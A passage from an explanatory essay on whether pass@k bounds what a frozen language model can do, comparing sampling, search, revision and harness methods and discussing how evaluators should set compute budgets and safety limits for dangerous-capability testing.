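Another of their experiments suggests a deeper reason for the failure. They let the base model write an answer, but wherever the trained model's likeliest next token differed from the base model's, they used the trained model's token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. By construction, the base model had ranked every replacement below some other token. Sharpening its probabilities one step at a time would make those choices rarer, so power sampling could favour them only where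 they led to unusually probable text later on. (The experiment uses two sets of weights, so its score is not evidence of what the base model can do by itself.)

### Better single answers and higher coverage

A new sampler can raise single-answer accuracy while lowering coverage, as reinforcement learning sometimes does. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.5 on half of the problems in a benchmark and 0.001 on the other half. If a new sampler raises the first rate to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.0005, pass@1 increases from 25% to 45%, but pass@1,000 falls from 82% to 70%. Someone who can check a thousand answers would therefore do better with the old sampler, even though the new one is better for someone who needs one good answer.

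Power sampling seems to do mainly the former. On MATH500, Karan and Du found that its pass@k curve starts well above that of ordinary sampling, but the two meet at large k. With only eight samples per problem from Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling solved 400 of the 500 MATH500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Ordinary sampling alone solved ten problems, and power sampling alone solved two. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Each power sample also took several times as much compute as an ordinary one.

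PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most noticeably for Sonnet, because it spreads attempts over many ideas, so fewer attempts use the model's first choice. But this also made it more likely that at least one of 200 attempts had the right idea. An evaluator who compared the methods only by pass@1 would have ranked PlanSearch below repeated sampling and missed a gain of over 20 points.

Forcing a single word can change the number of problems solved. In the AIME experiments, the trained model nearly always began with "Alright", while the base model's openings varied. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright" and sampled the rest as usual, its pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 13.2% and its pass@16 from 30% to 35%, or from 36 problems to 42. But forcing "Wait" at points where the trained model tends to use it lowered pass@16 to 20.8%.

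The gain from forcing responses to open with "Alright" is modest evidence that pass@16 is not a ceiling, since it takes no extra samples and hardly any extra tokens. Part of the gain may be noise, because the unmodified base model reached 31% at 16 samples in a separate run. The researchers drew only 16 samples per problem with the forced opening, and the gain could disappear by k = 256, where the unmodified model solves 61.6% of the problems.

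## Attempts that build on earlier results compared with independent attempts

In repeated sampling, the hundredth attempt at a problem starts from the same prompt as the first and can't use anything from the previous 99. A program can instead put earlier attempts, search results or notes into the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights stay frozen, but its chance of success can change from one attempt to the next.

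Write pᵢ for the probability that attempt i succeeds if every attempt before it has failed. For any method, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ).

If the attempts are independent, every pᵢ equals p, and the formula reduces to the usual one for pass@k. When p is 5%, ten independent attempts solve the problem 40% of the time. If the first failure gives the model a clue that raises its later success rate to 20%, ten attempts solve it 87% of the time. If the model instead tends to repeat its first mistake, and its later success rate drops to 2%, ten attempts solve it 21% of the time.

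Seeing earlier work can therefore help or hurt. The experiments suggest that the outcome depends largely on whether that work contains information the model did not already have.

### When the second search depends on the first

A question such as "What is the nationality of the director of Film X?" takes two searches, one for the film's director and one for that person's nationality. A model that may search only once has to guess the director's name to include it in its query. If there were 1,000 equally plausible directors, 64 independent attempts would include a search for the right one only 6% of the time. A model that may search twice can read the name in the first result and use it in the second query.

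In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) defined a metric based on this difference. PASS@(k,T) is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may include at most T rounds of tool use. They estimate it with the standard pass@k estimator, from 64 attempts per question at each value of T. An ordinary pass@k figure for an agent is PASS@(k,T) at the single value of T the experimenter chose.

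They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They used 100 bridge questions, which resemble the film example, and 100 comparison questions, which ask about two things named in the question, so neither search depends on the other. The search tool returned the best match from ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The table gives the model's coverage in percent, before any further training.

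| Questions | Searches per attempt (T) | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Bridge | 1 | 30.7 | 49.2 | 60.9 | 67.0 |
| Bridge | 2 | 34.1 | 50.9 | 65.4 | 76.0 |
| Bridge | 3 | 35.9 | 51.4 | 65.1 | 76.0 |
| Bridge | 5 | 36.3 | 53.5 | 67.5 | 77.0 |
| Comparison | 0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Comparison | 1 | 27.7 | 55.6 | 75.1 | 84.0 |
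| Comparison | 2 | 31.6 | 57.1 | 73.0 | 82.0 |
| Comparison | 3 | 20.1 | 44.7 | 68.3 | 81.0 |
| Comparison | 5 | 18.6 | 43.4 | 69.0 | 82.0 |

On bridge questions, allowing a second search per attempt raised coverage at 64 attempts from 67% to 76%, and allowing three more added only one point. The model's weights were the same throughout, so pass@64 with one search per attempt was not an upper bound on what the model could do in 64 attempts.

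However, two-search attempts can use twice as many searches, so a fairer test fixes the total. The paper's tables allow this comparison for bridge questions. With four searches, four one-search attempts solve 49% of the questions and two two-search attempts solve 43%. With 16 searches, the one-search attempts still lead, by 61% to 58%. The two are level at about 65% with 32 searches, and the two-search attempts lead by 72% to 67% with 64. Independent attempts therefore make better use of a small search budget on this test, while dependent searches are better once the easier questions have been solved.

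One-search attempts probably did so well because they had only ten paragraphs to search. A query about a director's nationality may match the right paragraph without containing the director's name. The same query would be less likely to find that paragraph in a search of the whole web.

The rows with no searches almost certainly understate how many questions the model can answer without searching. Many comparison questions have only two plausible answers, so 64 guesses should include the right answer to nearly all of those, yet the model solved 6% of the comparison questions. The prompt listed a search tool as available, and the model may have kept trying to search instead of answering.

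More searches sometimes made the results worse. In Zhai and colleagues' results, single-attempt success on comparison questions drops from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five, although they offer a proof that PASS@(k,T) never falls as T grows, on the grounds that a model can leave extra searches unused. One possible reason for the drop is that the model is sometimes right when it has to answer after two searches but goes wrong when it may continue. A user could avoid the loss by limiting the model to two searches, so V(B), the best that any method can do within a budget B, still never falls as B grows.

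The same paper reports that reinforcement learning raised the number of bridge questions solved from 77 to 81 out of 100, with 64 attempts of up to five searches each. The trained model gained five questions and lost one. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 22% of the time. Training also changed the model's weights, so the result does not describe a fixed model.

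### Revision against voting at equal token cost

Unlike a search result, which can contain information new to the model, an earlier attempt contains only what the same model wrote. Rereading it might still reveal a mistake.

Two well-known methods rely on this possibility. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. In Reflexion, the model judges whether its answer is right and, if it decides not, writes down what went wrong and tries again. Both can use several times as many tokens as a single answer, so beating a single answer would be weak evidence that they are better than independent sampling. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared them with a majority vote over independent answers that used the same number of generated tokens. The study used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. It measured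 whether the final answer was right, not coverage, and no method was given the correct answer.

Reflexion was hard to test because the smallest model labeled all its first answers correct and so never tried again. Mirzaei therefore added a forced version, in which the model goes through three rounds of reflection even when it has labeled its answer correct. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each vote using as many tokens as the method to its left.

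| Model and test | One answer at temperature 0 | Self-Refine | Vote | Forced Reflexion | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 76.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 | 43.3 | 52.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 92.9 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 73.5 |

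Self-Refine used about five or six times as many tokens as the single answer and had exactly the same accuracy in five of the six tests. Forced Reflexion never did better than the single answer and usually did slightly worse. Both scored lower than the vote in every test, Self-Refine by 3.6 to 6.3 points and forced Reflexion by 4.2 to 10.1.

Most of these gaps are not conclusive on their own. Mirzaei made 36 comparisons across seven methods, and no method significantly beat the vote. Methods did significantly worse than the vote in ten comparisons after a correction for multiple testing within each combination of model and test, but in only two after a correction across all 36. Reflexion in its published form, which Mirzaei ran only on the two smaller models, was never significantly worse. The consistent direction of the gaps is more persuasive than any single gap, although results for the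 same model and test are not independent because they use the same questions.

Part of the deficit on MATH-500 may come from a limit of 1,024 tokens per call, which cut off many long solutions. This hurts methods that return one answer more than voting, which can still succeed when a few samples are unfinished. On the 109 MATH-500 questions where every method and every sample from the 7B model produced a readable answer, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and fell just short of statistical significance.

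This is good evidence against self-criticism for someone who needs a single answer and can't check it, but it is weaker evidence about pass@k. A user with a verifier would stop at the first right answer, so it wouldn't matter if a later revision made it wrong. A comparison with pass@k therefore has to count a problem as solved if any version of the answer was right.

### Coverage from revisions and from parallel samples

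In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared repeated revision with independent sampling on 90 AIME problems. They tested QwQ and R1-Distill-32B, two open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. To prompt a revision, they deleted the model's final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let it continue. They did this 40 times in a row. They also drew ten independent samples. At the same number of generated tokens, the independent samples raised coverage considerably more for both models.

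However, the revisions were short. All 40 together roughly tripled the length of a solution, so each added about a twentieth of the original length. For the same number of tokens, the experiment therefore compared 40 short revisions with about two extra full attempts.

When the models reconsidered their wrong answers, they always corrected fewer than 10% of them. R1-Distill-32B kept its wrong answer in 72% of cases. QwQ did so in only 32%, but it mostly switched to another wrong answer, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

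Revision had an advantage at small budgets if the user needed a single answer. R1-Distill-32B's accuracy improved until the model had written about 10,000 tokens. A majority vote over independent samples is useful only with at least three answers.

A newer experiment gave revision a better chance by letting the model write a complete new answer each time. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 independent answers with 60 answers from each of three methods that build on earlier ones. The first is Self-Refine. In the second, reasoning cache, the model condenses its work so far into a one-page summary and answers again with the summary in its prompt. In the third, recursive self-aggregation, the model writes 12 answers and then four more batches of 12, basing each new answer on three random ones from the previous batch.

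The table gives the coverage, in percent, of GPT OSS 120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 120 billion parameters. The benchmarks are 400 olympiad problems (IMO-AnswerBench), 39 harder mathematics problems (AMO-Bench-P) and 100 puzzles based on small games (Reasoning Gym Games).

| 60 answers from | IMO-AnswerBench | AMO-Bench-P | Reasoning Gym Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 82.8 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
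| Reasoning cache | 81.3 | 64.1 | 77.0 |
| Self-Refine | 84.3 | 62.4 | 80.7 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 80.0 | 66.7 | 79.0 |

No method differs from independent sampling by more than three points, and one problem on AMO-Bench-P is worth 2.6 points. All the methods produce the same number of answers, but Self-Refine also writes a critique before each new answer and reasoning cache writes a summary, so independent sampling would probably look somewhat better if every method used the same number of tokens.

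Within this group of experiments, these results best support treating pass@k as an approximate ceiling. With one set of weights and no outside help, three quite different ways of building on earlier answers reached about the same coverage as independent sampling. But the averages don't show whether the methods solved the same problems, so pass@k might still not be a ceiling on individual problems.

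### Runs that return to the same answers

Rance and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to runs that stop exploring. They call a group of similar answers an attractor if a run that enters it has at least a 90% chance of staying there at the next step. To find attractors, they summarised each answer, grouped the summaries by meaning, and recorded how often runs moved from one group to another. They did this for 27 combinations of three methods, three models and the three benchmarks. On average, 53.8% of the runs had entered an attractor by their fourth step.

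In one example, two Self-Refine runs worked on a problem about the diagonals of a polygon with 1,001 sides. The first run started with the right answer, 499,000, and kept it. The second made a different error in each of its first three answers. From the fourth answer on, it repeated a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

As the first run shows, an attractor is harmless if it contains the right answer. To estimate how often attractors do harm, Rance and colleagues compared pairs of runs that used the same method and model on the same problem and both ended in an attractor. In 15.4% of the pairs, one run's attractor contained only wrong answers while the other's included the right one. In at least those cases, the model could find the right answer, but one run got stuck on wrong answers.

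An experiment on a much simpler task shows another way earlier output can hurt. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even though it was scored only on whether it had correctly updated the previous total. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason before they answer were not affected. The effect therefore may not explain the behaviour of GPT OSS 120B, which reasons first.

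Getting a single model out of an attractor proved difficult. Rance and colleagues tried rewording the problem before every answer and raising the temperature, but neither clearly improved coverage. Switching at random between GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models did improve it, raising coverage on IMO-AnswerBench from 80.0% to 87.2% with recursive self-aggregation. The weaker models contributed almost nothing when all three answered independently.

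On one problem that none of the three models could solve alone, GPT OSS 120B kept giving the answer 17,424. One of the weaker models proposed 132, which was also wrong. When GPT OSS 120B had to reconcile the two answers, it found an inconsistency in its own argument, and two steps later it reached the right answer, 69,169. Rance and colleagues picked this example by hand, and the gain comes from three sets of weights, so it isn't evidence against a ceiling on what one frozen model can do. It does suggest that GPT OSS 120B kept repeating its wrong answer because nothing in its context contradicted it.

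### How much the feedback tells the model

Suppose someone has ten guesses at a number between 1 and 1,000. Ten independent random guesses find it about 1% of the time, and avoiding repeats barely helps. But if the guesser learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower, ten guesses are always enough.

The experiments fit the same pattern. Coverage rose in the experiment with search, where a result that names the director rules out every other director at once. In the three studies of revision, the model had only its earlier text and its own opinion of that text. Zeng's team added a word such as "Wait", Mirzaei never told the model whether an answer was right, and Rance's team deliberately left out tools and verifiers trained for the task.

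Mirzaei also tested how well a model judges its own answers by having it pick the best of eight of its own solutions and comparing that choice with a majority vote over the same eight. For the 1.5B and 3B models, the model's choice was less accurate than the vote by 5 to 17 points. For the 7B model, the gap was two points or less and could have been chance. The gap was smaller mostly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7B model's choice was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. Those percentages come from only 8 and 24 disagreements, but they give little reason to trust a revision that relies on the model's own judgement.

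More accurate feedback can reverse the result. According to Zeng and colleagues, Ziru Chen and colleagues (2024) compared planning methods and found that revision beat picking the best of several independent samples once the feedback was more than 90% accurate. Wolf and colleagues' theorem on reflection is consistent with this, since its large savings depend on the model finding its early mistakes.

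Pass@k assumes that a verifier checks every attempt, and a user who has one can also give the model the verdict before it tries again. The revision experiments withheld the verdict, so they underestimate what the user could do. A bare verdict of "wrong" may not add much on a problem with many possible answers, as the guessing game shows. A failed test that shows the input and the faulty output should help more, because the model can use these to find the part of the program to check.

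The near-equal results of revision and independent sampling on olympiad problems are therefore weak evidence about programming, web research or any other task where the model can act and get feedback. On those tasks, pass@k with short attempts could greatly underestimate what the same model can do.

### One model under two harnesses

However much feedback a model receives, it can use only what is still in its context. The harness, the program that connects the model to its task, affects how much of the earlier record the model sees at each step. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might consist of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens after each move.

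Suppose one harness shows the model only its last few moves, and the model solves 60% of the games in one run each. A second harness also lets the model keep notes on the rules it has worked out, and the same model then solves 95%.

Both harnesses use the same weights, so 60% understates what this model can do by 35 points.

But two single-run scores don't show whether the second harness beats repeated sampling. Testing that would take several independent runs with the first harness, using as much total computation as the second one used. If the first harness gave the model a 60% chance on every game, four runs would together solve about 97% of the games, more than the second harness did. If the model solved the same 60% of games every time, more runs would not raise the total.

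## Turning a sample budget into a limit on compute

Comparing two harnesses at equal compute requires a unit of compute, as does capping how much users may use on each task. The number of attempts, k, is a poor unit because one attempt can be a short answer from a small model or a three-day session with tools.

### What an attempt costs

Brown and colleagues convert samples into floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications the hardware performs. Each token takes about two operations per parameter of the model, plus some for attention, which grow with the length of the text so far. The model processes the prompt once, and each sample adds the operations for its own tokens. With a 10,000-token prompt and 500-token answers, one sample takes 10,500 tokens and a hundred samples take 60,000, less than six times as many.

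One sample from Llama-3-70B-Instruct takes about as much compute as nine equally long samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At equal FLOPs, the smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F-MATH, but the larger one nearly always had higher coverage on CodeContests.

Brown's team also compared costs on the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, using 2024 prices. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue solved 24.00% with GPT-4o for $39 and 26.70% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $51. If each model had one attempt per issue, the DeepSeek model would have come last, at 15.9%. The ranking of these models depends on whether the budget limits attempts or dollars.

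For agents, even the number of tokens depends on how one counts. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each step adds 1,500 tokens of new input and 500 tokens of output. Each step's input also includes all the earlier tokens, which the provider caches and charges for at a lower rate. The full run uses 200,000 new tokens and 9.9 million cached ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives agents 100 million tokens per task, counts cached tokens in full, for a total of 10.1 million. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts cached input at a tenth and output at double, for a total of 1.24 million.

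*When Agents Slow Down* argues for its choice of count by saying that the two kinds become proportional in long runs, so switching between them moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. That is a good argument for comparing curves, but a legal limit is a single point on the axis, and here the choice of count moves it by a factor of eight.

Tools and checks cost money too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, plots its cost curves with and without the price of web searches. McFadyen and colleagues exclude the grading model's tokens from their budgets. This omission makes little difference when the grading model is small, but if checking an answer takes as much compute as writing it, a user who stays within a cap on generation can use twice the stated amount.

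### The uplift factor

A new method has an uplift factor of m at a budget of k ordinary attempts if, with the same compute, it solves as many problems as mk ordinary attempts. If the unsolved share of problems falls as k^(−b), the new method multiplies that share by m^(−b). With b = 0.3 and m = 10, m^(−b) is 0.50, so the unsolved share halves although the cap is unchanged.

A safety limit usually concerns the low end of the coverage curve, where the model solves very little. The exponentiated power law also applies there. With b = 0.3, a tenfold uplift changes a coverage of c to roughly the square root of c, so 84% becomes 92%, which halves the unsolved share, while 2% becomes 14%. A regulator who chose the cap because the model solved 2% of the dangerous tasks would therefore underestimate its coverage after the uplift by a factor of seven.

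Whatever the shape of the curve, taking m times as many independent samples can multiply coverage by at most m, so with m = 10 the 2% can become at most 20%. To be sure that coverage doesn't exceed 2%, the regulator would have to cut the cap to a tenth.

A single value of m describes a method fairly if the method shifts the whole coverage curve sideways on a logarithmic scale. This happens if the method divides the compute used by every attempt by m without changing the chance of success. It also happens almost exactly if the method multiplies every problem's success rate by m, as long as those rates remain small.

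Several methods don't behave this way. The power sampling curve starts above the ordinary sampling curve and meets it at large k, so its m falls towards 1. On the bridge questions, attempts with two searches have an m below 1 when the total number of searches is small and above 1 when it is large. Sometimes m can't be measured. For example, nobody knows how many one-search attempts would match 64 two-search attempts, or whether any number would.

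With checks on partial answers, m can also grow without limit as problems get longer. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the answer, a perfect check after every step gives an m of about 7 for 200 steps, 55 for 400 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps. An m measured on short tasks is therefore not a safe margin for long ones.

### Gains measured in training compute

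An earlier measure of the same kind is the compute-equivalent gain, introduced by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match the improvement from a given technique. The gain was above 5 for most of the techniques they surveyed and above 20 for some.

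Many of these techniques include some fine-tuning, so their gains don't show what a model can do with frozen weights. Among the techniques that leave the weights unchanged, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped as much as multiplying training compute by more than 26 on one set of language tests, but only by about 2 on two others. Asking the model to reason step by step helped as much as multiplying training compute by about 9 on grade-school mathematics.

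Repeated sampling is itself on the list. An AlphaCode model with 300 million parameters and a million samples per problem beat one with 9 billion parameters and a thousand samples. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 100 times as much compute to train, so drawing a thousand times as many samples more than made up for using a hundredth of the training compute.

A compute-equivalent gain can't be read directly as an m, because it doesn't count the compute needed to run the technique. With LATS, a program that has the model search a tree of possible actions, GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval than GPT-4 did with ordinary prompting, for an estimated gain of more than 10. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem. Finding its m would require comparing it with about 80 ordinary samples from GPT-3.5.

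Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their individual figures are rough. They relied on other people's experiments, and one fitted estimate was 1.2 million. A gain can also be large only because more training barely helps on the chosen test, and if training doesn't help at all, the measure is meaningless. The uplift factor has the same weakness where more samples no longer improve results.

Later measurements mostly report the change in the score, which is easier to obtain. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers within a single run and counted the best one. This multiplied the success rate by factors ranging from 1.11 on FrontierMath to 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't, so the gain depends heavily on what the user can check.

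### How evaluators set their budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also compared the budgets that published evaluations typically use with much larger ones. Some published limits are in turns or hours, so the researchers converted them to tokens by checking how many their own runs had used by that point. For example, 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro came to about 16 million tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, points |
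|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The last three rows look similar but support different conclusions. On HealthBench, a budget 600 times as large barely improved results, so longer runs of this kind seem to have stopped helping. On TerminalBench, the budget grew by less than half, and all six models were still improving when it ran out.

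The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found the largest effects in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which an ordinary user could easily afford. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

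The institute nevertheless keeps a cap of 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap understates what models can do but keeps results comparable. Without it, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate its measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* put that length at roughly 2 hours for the best models with 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. The lower cap makes sense for tracking trends but is a bad basis for a safety limit.

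AISI also finds that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. A cap on tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished *The Last Ones*, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, until it had at least 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed 10 million tokens per attempt would have recorded only failures, however many attempts they ran.

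AISI reports successes out of ten attempts for its hardest tests, so readers can calculate more than they could from a single score. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed another simulated attack, *Cooling Tower*, in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The standard estimator gives a pass@3 of 71% for this result.

These results may not carry over to other kinds of tasks. AISI notes that METR's findings suggest weaker gains from very large budgets on some software tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* found that spending more helped agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve their results on a test of investigating attacks.

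### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying agent setups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, while the stated cost of the benchmark run was roughly $20,000.

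The three extra solutions seem to owe more to longer attempts than to repetition. Each of the four successful attempts on these problems cost more than $300:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

If the evaluators had stopped each of these repeated attempts at $300, the attempts would have solved only the same two problems as the benchmark run. This is only suggestive because there were so few attempts, and a model told it has a larger budget may also work more slowly.

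OpenAI had not published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the program at first calculated its costs using an older model's prices, which were about half the true rate. Attempts that appeared to stop at the $300 limit had spent $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and removed a solution to problem 1 because it had cost $405. The run therefore solved three problems with the budget the model actually had, but only two within the official limit. The stated $20,000 also appears to be what 68 attempts would have cost if they had stopped at $300, since 65 failures at the true prices come to about $36,000.

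The failures are weak evidence of what the model could do with more money. Another 56 conjectures each remained unsolved after two to five attempts. Even on a problem that it solves 63% of the time, the model would fail three attempts in a row in one case out of twenty. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 in total. The solutions from outside Epoch show that a failed $300 attempt is not evidence that a problem is out of reach, though they don't show what GPT-6 Astra can do.

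### What a usable limit has to state

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of dangerous capabilities as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures start before the model reaches a worrying level of capability. To turn that advice into a limit on compute, an evaluator has to specify seven things. The example is invented.

| What to state | Example |
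|---|---|
| Model | One exact set of weights, with no further training |
| Tasks | The average over 100 named hacking tasks |
| Method class | Prompts and programs written before seeing the tasks, with a command line but no web access or other models |
| Verifier | A hidden password that the agent must find, with a reply after each guess |
| Budget unit | 5 million tokens per task, counting cached tokens in full |
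| Confidence level | 95% |
| Margin for better methods | Up to ten times as efficient as the attempts tested |

Suppose the evaluator has run 60 independent attempts on each of 100 tasks, with a million tokens per attempt, and all 6,000 have failed. By the rule of three, the tasks' success rates add up to at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. A user who stays within the cap can make five such attempts per task and should solve at most 0.25% of the tasks. With the tenfold margin, the five attempts count as 50 and the limit rises to 2.5%. With a hundredfold margin, the limit would be 22%.

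The tenfold margin affects the answer far more than the statistics do. It is a judgement about methods the evaluator hasn't tried, whereas the 95% figure accounts only for chance in the 6,000 draws. The evaluator should remove some of this guesswork by also running attempts that use the whole cap. *The Last Ones* shows that one attempt with 5 million tokens may succeed where any number of attempts with a million would fail.

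Widening the method class can matter more than adding samples. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI pooled its results on the original FrontierMath problems. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other setup solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. The systems used different models, so search may not explain the whole difference. Still, a bound for agents without web access is weak evidence about what users with web access can do.

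The unit also determines how long the limit lasts. A cap in dollars loosens whenever the price of a token falls, even if nobody invents a better method. A cap in tokens isn't affected by price, but it has to be reset for each new model, and it fails as soon as someone finds a method whose gains exceed the margin.
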